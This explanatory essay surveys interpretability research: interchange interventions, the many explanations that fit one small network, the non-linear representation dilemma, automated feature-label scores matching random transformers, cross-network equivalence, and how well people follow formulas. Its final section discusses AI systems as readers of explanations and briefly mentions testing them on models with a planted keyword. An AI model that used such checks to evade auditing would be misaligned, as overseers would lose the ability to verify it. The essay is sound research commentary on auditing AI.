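A network that computes (*a* + *b*) × *c* could add first, finding *s* = *a* + *b* and multiplying it by *c*, or multiply first, finding *p* = *a* × *c* and adding *b* × *c*. The two procedures agree on every input, so only the intermediate steps can show which one the network uses. A researcher who believes that it adds first, and that a certain unit holds *s*, can test this with two inputs. For *a* = 2, *b* = 3 and *c* = 4, *s* is 5, *p* is 8 and the output is 20. For *a* = 1, *b* = 6 and *c* = 3, *s* is 7 and *p* is 3. The researcher runs the network on the first input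 but replaces the unit's value with its value from the second. If the unit holds *s*, the output should be 7 × 4 = 28. If the network multiplies first and the unit holds *p*, the output should be 3 + 12 = 15.

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if its variables can be matched to parts of the network so that every change to a variable has the same effect as the matching change to the network. In practice, researchers try a sample of swaps like the one above and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps where the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. This test is stricter than checking outputs alone, and it gives a precise meaning to the faithfulness of an explanation. Ideally, only one algorithm could pass it.

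### Many explanations of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this hope on networks small enough for a computer to go through the possible explanations. Their main example has two inputs and two hidden layers of three units each. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler gates, such as "*a* or *b*, but not both" and "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*".

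They first searched for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed, and found 85. They then looked for ways to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, consistently with the units that feed into it. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

This ambiguity arises partly because a unit can take many values but a gate only two. For example, a unit's value might be 0 if both inputs are 0, 1 if one of them is 1, and 2 if both are. The unit is an OR gate if we count all values above 0.5 as "on", but an AND gate if we count only values above 1.5. The rest of the circuit has to fit the choice, which rules out some interpretations but evidently leaves many.

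Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and using swaps to look for it in the network. They tried only two algorithms for XOR, and both fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

The problem was worse in larger networks. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four gates. A larger network trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone.

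These totals probably overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, even if the parts overlap. Two circuits that differ by one redundant unit may be incompatible only in a technical sense. But the two algorithms for XOR describe different steps, and both passed the test perfectly.

Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one in these experiments, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that an explanation should be rejected for using one more unit than a completely different one. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, or to pass several kinds of test. They also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different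 terms but make the same predictions. Having two accounts that work equally well is likewise not a problem for someone who only wants to predict and control a network.

That reply is reasonable as long as the accounts agree on every case that matters. The cases that matter to an auditor may include inputs and interventions that nobody has tried, and two accounts that fit all past tests could differ on those. Having both accounts would then be useful, because an experiment for which they predict different results would show which to discard.

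### Almost any algorithm in almost any network

In a large network, a variable such as *s* is unlikely to have a unit of its own. Researchers therefore translate a layer's activations *h* into new coordinates before the swap and translate them back afterwards:

new coordinates = φ(*h*)

activations after the swap = φ⁻¹(new coordinates with one part replaced)

The function φ must be reversible, and researchers train it to make the swaps agree with the algorithm as often as possible. They usually allow only rotations, so each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the activations. This restriction fits the common assumption that features are directions, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require it.

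Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this restriction the test becomes empty. If φ can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves the task, under a few further conditions:

- it must be possible to list all the inputs, as it is for text;
- no two inputs may produce the same activations in any layer;
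- in each layer, some activations must lead to each possible output;
- the network must have enough units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

Sutter and colleagues argue that real language models come close to meeting these conditions, though they admit that some models may not.

The theorem holds because every layer still contains all the information about the input. An unrestricted φ can recover the input from the activations and compute whatever value the algorithm needs. After the swap, φ⁻¹ can produce activations that lead the network to the required output. φ then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

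The problem also appears in practice. Sutter and colleagues used the task with two names and a simple algorithm that checks whether the first or the second name is repeated, then chooses the other. They tested the algorithm on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a complex φ, it predicted the result of 100% of the swaps, even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but with the most complex φ the match was almost perfect at every stage, including before training. With rotations, the match improved roughly as the model's ability improved.

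Even the location of a variable can depend on the choice of φ. In another task, a small network had to compare two pairs of vectors. When φ was a rotation, the result of each comparison seemed hard to find in the third layer. With a more complex φ, the difference between the layers disappeared.

One defence is to test φ on material that wasn't used to train it. When Sutter and colleagues tested φ on names that were not in its training data, the match became poor, which suggests that the complex φ had partly memorised the names. φ still worked on new examples with familiar names, so a routine test on held-out data would not have exposed the memorisation.

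The other defence is to restrict φ to rotations, which blocks the theorem. But nobody has shown that networks store everything in this simple way, and there is evidence that they don't always. Sutter and colleagues find it intuitive that the better behaviour of rotations supports the simple view, but say they can't justify this formally. Rotations also sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the network got the task right, so even they may add something the network lacks.

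A more flexible rule would count φ, the map that translates the activations, as part of the explanation. "Check which name is repeated and choose the other" is a short algorithm, but if it fits only after an eight-layer network that nobody understands has translated the activations, the full explanation is neither short nor readable. A rotation of a large layer also contains many numbers, but each has the same simple role. This rule doesn't determine how much complexity to accept for a given gain in accuracy, the question Sutter and colleagues leave open.

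### Readable features in random networks

Sparse autoencoders raise a similar worry about features. To check a feature's label, researchers commonly give a language model the label and some passages of text, ask it to predict where the feature is active, and score the label by how accurate the predictions are. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that these scores don't distinguish a trained transformer from one with random weights.

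A transformer with random weights still assigns a fixed vector to every token, so "pie" produces a recognisable pattern in the activations each time it occurs. An autoencoder can find the direction of that pattern, and the label "the word *pie*" will then be correct. The transformer only preserves structure that was already in the text. A high score therefore shows that the label fits the activations, but not that the network learned anything about pies in training.

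Researchers can use random networks as a control. If a method gives equally good results on a random network, those results can't be evidence of what training produced. The control doesn't show that every feature of a trained model is worthless. Interventions provide a different kind of evidence. For example, replacing Texas features with California features made Haiku answer "Sacramento", which a random network could not have done because it contains no information about capitals.

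### When two accounts count as the same

If many accounts fit one network, comparing families of networks instead may help. Sun and Toneva (2026) propose in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that two algorithms are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This definition lets them ask whether two networks work the same way without first describing how either works.

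Their method makes variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect the behaviour in question. It then checks whether a variant of the first network has internal representations closer to those of the first network or to those of the second, and does the same for a variant of the second. If both networks use the same algorithm, each variant should be closer to its own network only about half the time. Over *n* rounds of two comparisons each, let *s* be the number of times a variant is closer to its own network. The score is

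congruity = 1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|

If half of the comparisons go each way, *s* equals *n* and the score is 1. If every variant is closer to its own network, *s* is 2*n* and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva tested this on networks with known algorithms for checking whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. They trained 100 networks for each algorithm, using the method from *InterpBench*. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm had high scores. Pairs with different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, while a network that sorts paired with one that counts scored 0.01. So the score can also reflect how closely two algorithms are related.

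They then turned to language models and the task with names. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for this task and Pythia models use another. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If this holds up, someone could study a small Pythia model and apply the explanation to one more than ten times its size.

Sun and Toneva acknowledge that the method still needs restrictions on how networks and algorithms can be translated into each other. If any translation is allowed, every network implements every algorithm and the comparison is meaningless. Making variants of a language model also requires knowing which parts of it matter for the task, so any mistakes in identifying this circuit carry over into the comparison. A high score shows that two models work alike, but not how they work.

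### What people can work out from a formula

An explanation can be correct and still be too hard for its readers. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, measured this for mathematical formulas. They recruited 334 people through university departments, Reddit and Twitter, and gave each of them eight multiple-choice questions with four options. Half of the questions were about simulatability. One example gives the formula

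(5*x*₁ + 1) / cos(*x*₂ − 3.14)

and asks which option is closest to the output for *x*₁ = 8 and *x*₂ = 6.28. The numerator is 41 and the cosine is about −1, so the answer is −41. The other half were about decomposability. They asked, for example, whether a formula always has a value when one variable changes within a certain range.

People also rated how confident they were in each answer. Virgolin and colleagues multiplied the share of correct answers by the average confidence, and looked for features of the formulas that predict the result. On a scale from 0 to 100, they obtained

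score = 79.1 − 0.2*L* − 0.5*O* − 3.4*F* − 4.5*C*

Here *L* is the total number of variables, constants and operations, and *O* is the number of operations. *F* is the number of operations beyond basic arithmetic, such as sines and square roots, and *C* is the number of times one of these is applied directly to another.

Adding "+ *x*" to a formula introduces one operation and one variable, which lowers the score by 0.9 points. Putting a sine around part of the formula lowers it by 4.1 points, or by 8.6 if that part is a square root. The difficulty of each step therefore mattered much more than the number of steps. If the same is true of decision trees, a tree with ten questions about weighted sums could be harder to follow than one with thirty questions in plain words.

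This equation is only a rough guide, since it accounts for about half of the variation in the scores. Many of the participants were students or researchers, and people with less training in mathematics would probably have done worse. The formulas also had at most about 30 parts and were much smaller than those a language model wrote to imitate clinical prediction models.

Readers need to do more with an explanation than work out the model's output. In 2011, Johan Huysmans and colleagues compared trees, rules and tables as forms of explanation. In 2020, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested whether explanations help people predict a model's behavior, and in 2021 Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues studied how well people can simulate a model and spot its errors. Someone who can simulate a model may still miss its errors. For example, a person can follow each step of a formula for house prices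 correctly and not notice that it ignores the size of the house.

The size of the largest tree that people can follow depends on the questions and the task. Virgolin and colleagues treat formulas with more than 100 parts as definitely not interpretable, but they chose this limit rather than measuring it. Errors also add up along a path. If someone answers each question correctly 99% of the time, they reach the right leaf about 90% of the time after ten questions and 74% after thirty. At 95% per question, these figures fall to 60% and 21%.

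These figures are for a single path. To say which applicants a tree would refuse a loan, a reader has to compare all the paths that lead to a refusal, and even a tree with ten levels can have 1,024 leaves.

### Explanations for an AI reader

An AI system wouldn't have these limits. It could follow a path through a tree with a billion leaves in an instant, and search the whole tree for every path that leads to a refusal. But it could also run the original network, so being able to work through an explanation would give it no advantage over having the weights. To be useful to it, an explanation would have to allow something that running the network doesn't, such as proving a claim about all inputs or predicting the side effects of an edit.

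AI systems are already readers of a kind when they read weights or check feature labels. People knew the right answers, so they noticed that GPT-6 Astra had misread the rules of unfamiliar games. They noticed the weakness of the label scores by using random networks as a control.

An AI reader could also make some very long explanations useful, such as those the Alignment Research Center wants for its automatic tests. A company could then learn that a model is safe to release, which is one of the main purposes of interpretability, but people would still not understand how the model works.

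People would still need a reason to believe the AI reader, which is itself a network that nobody fully understands. They could require it to give evidence that a simple program can check, such as a proof. Where no proof is available, researchers can test the reader on networks whose mechanisms they know, including compiled transformers and models with a planted keyword. A reader should pass these tests before people use it, though it could still miss a mechanism unlike any that people thought of planting.
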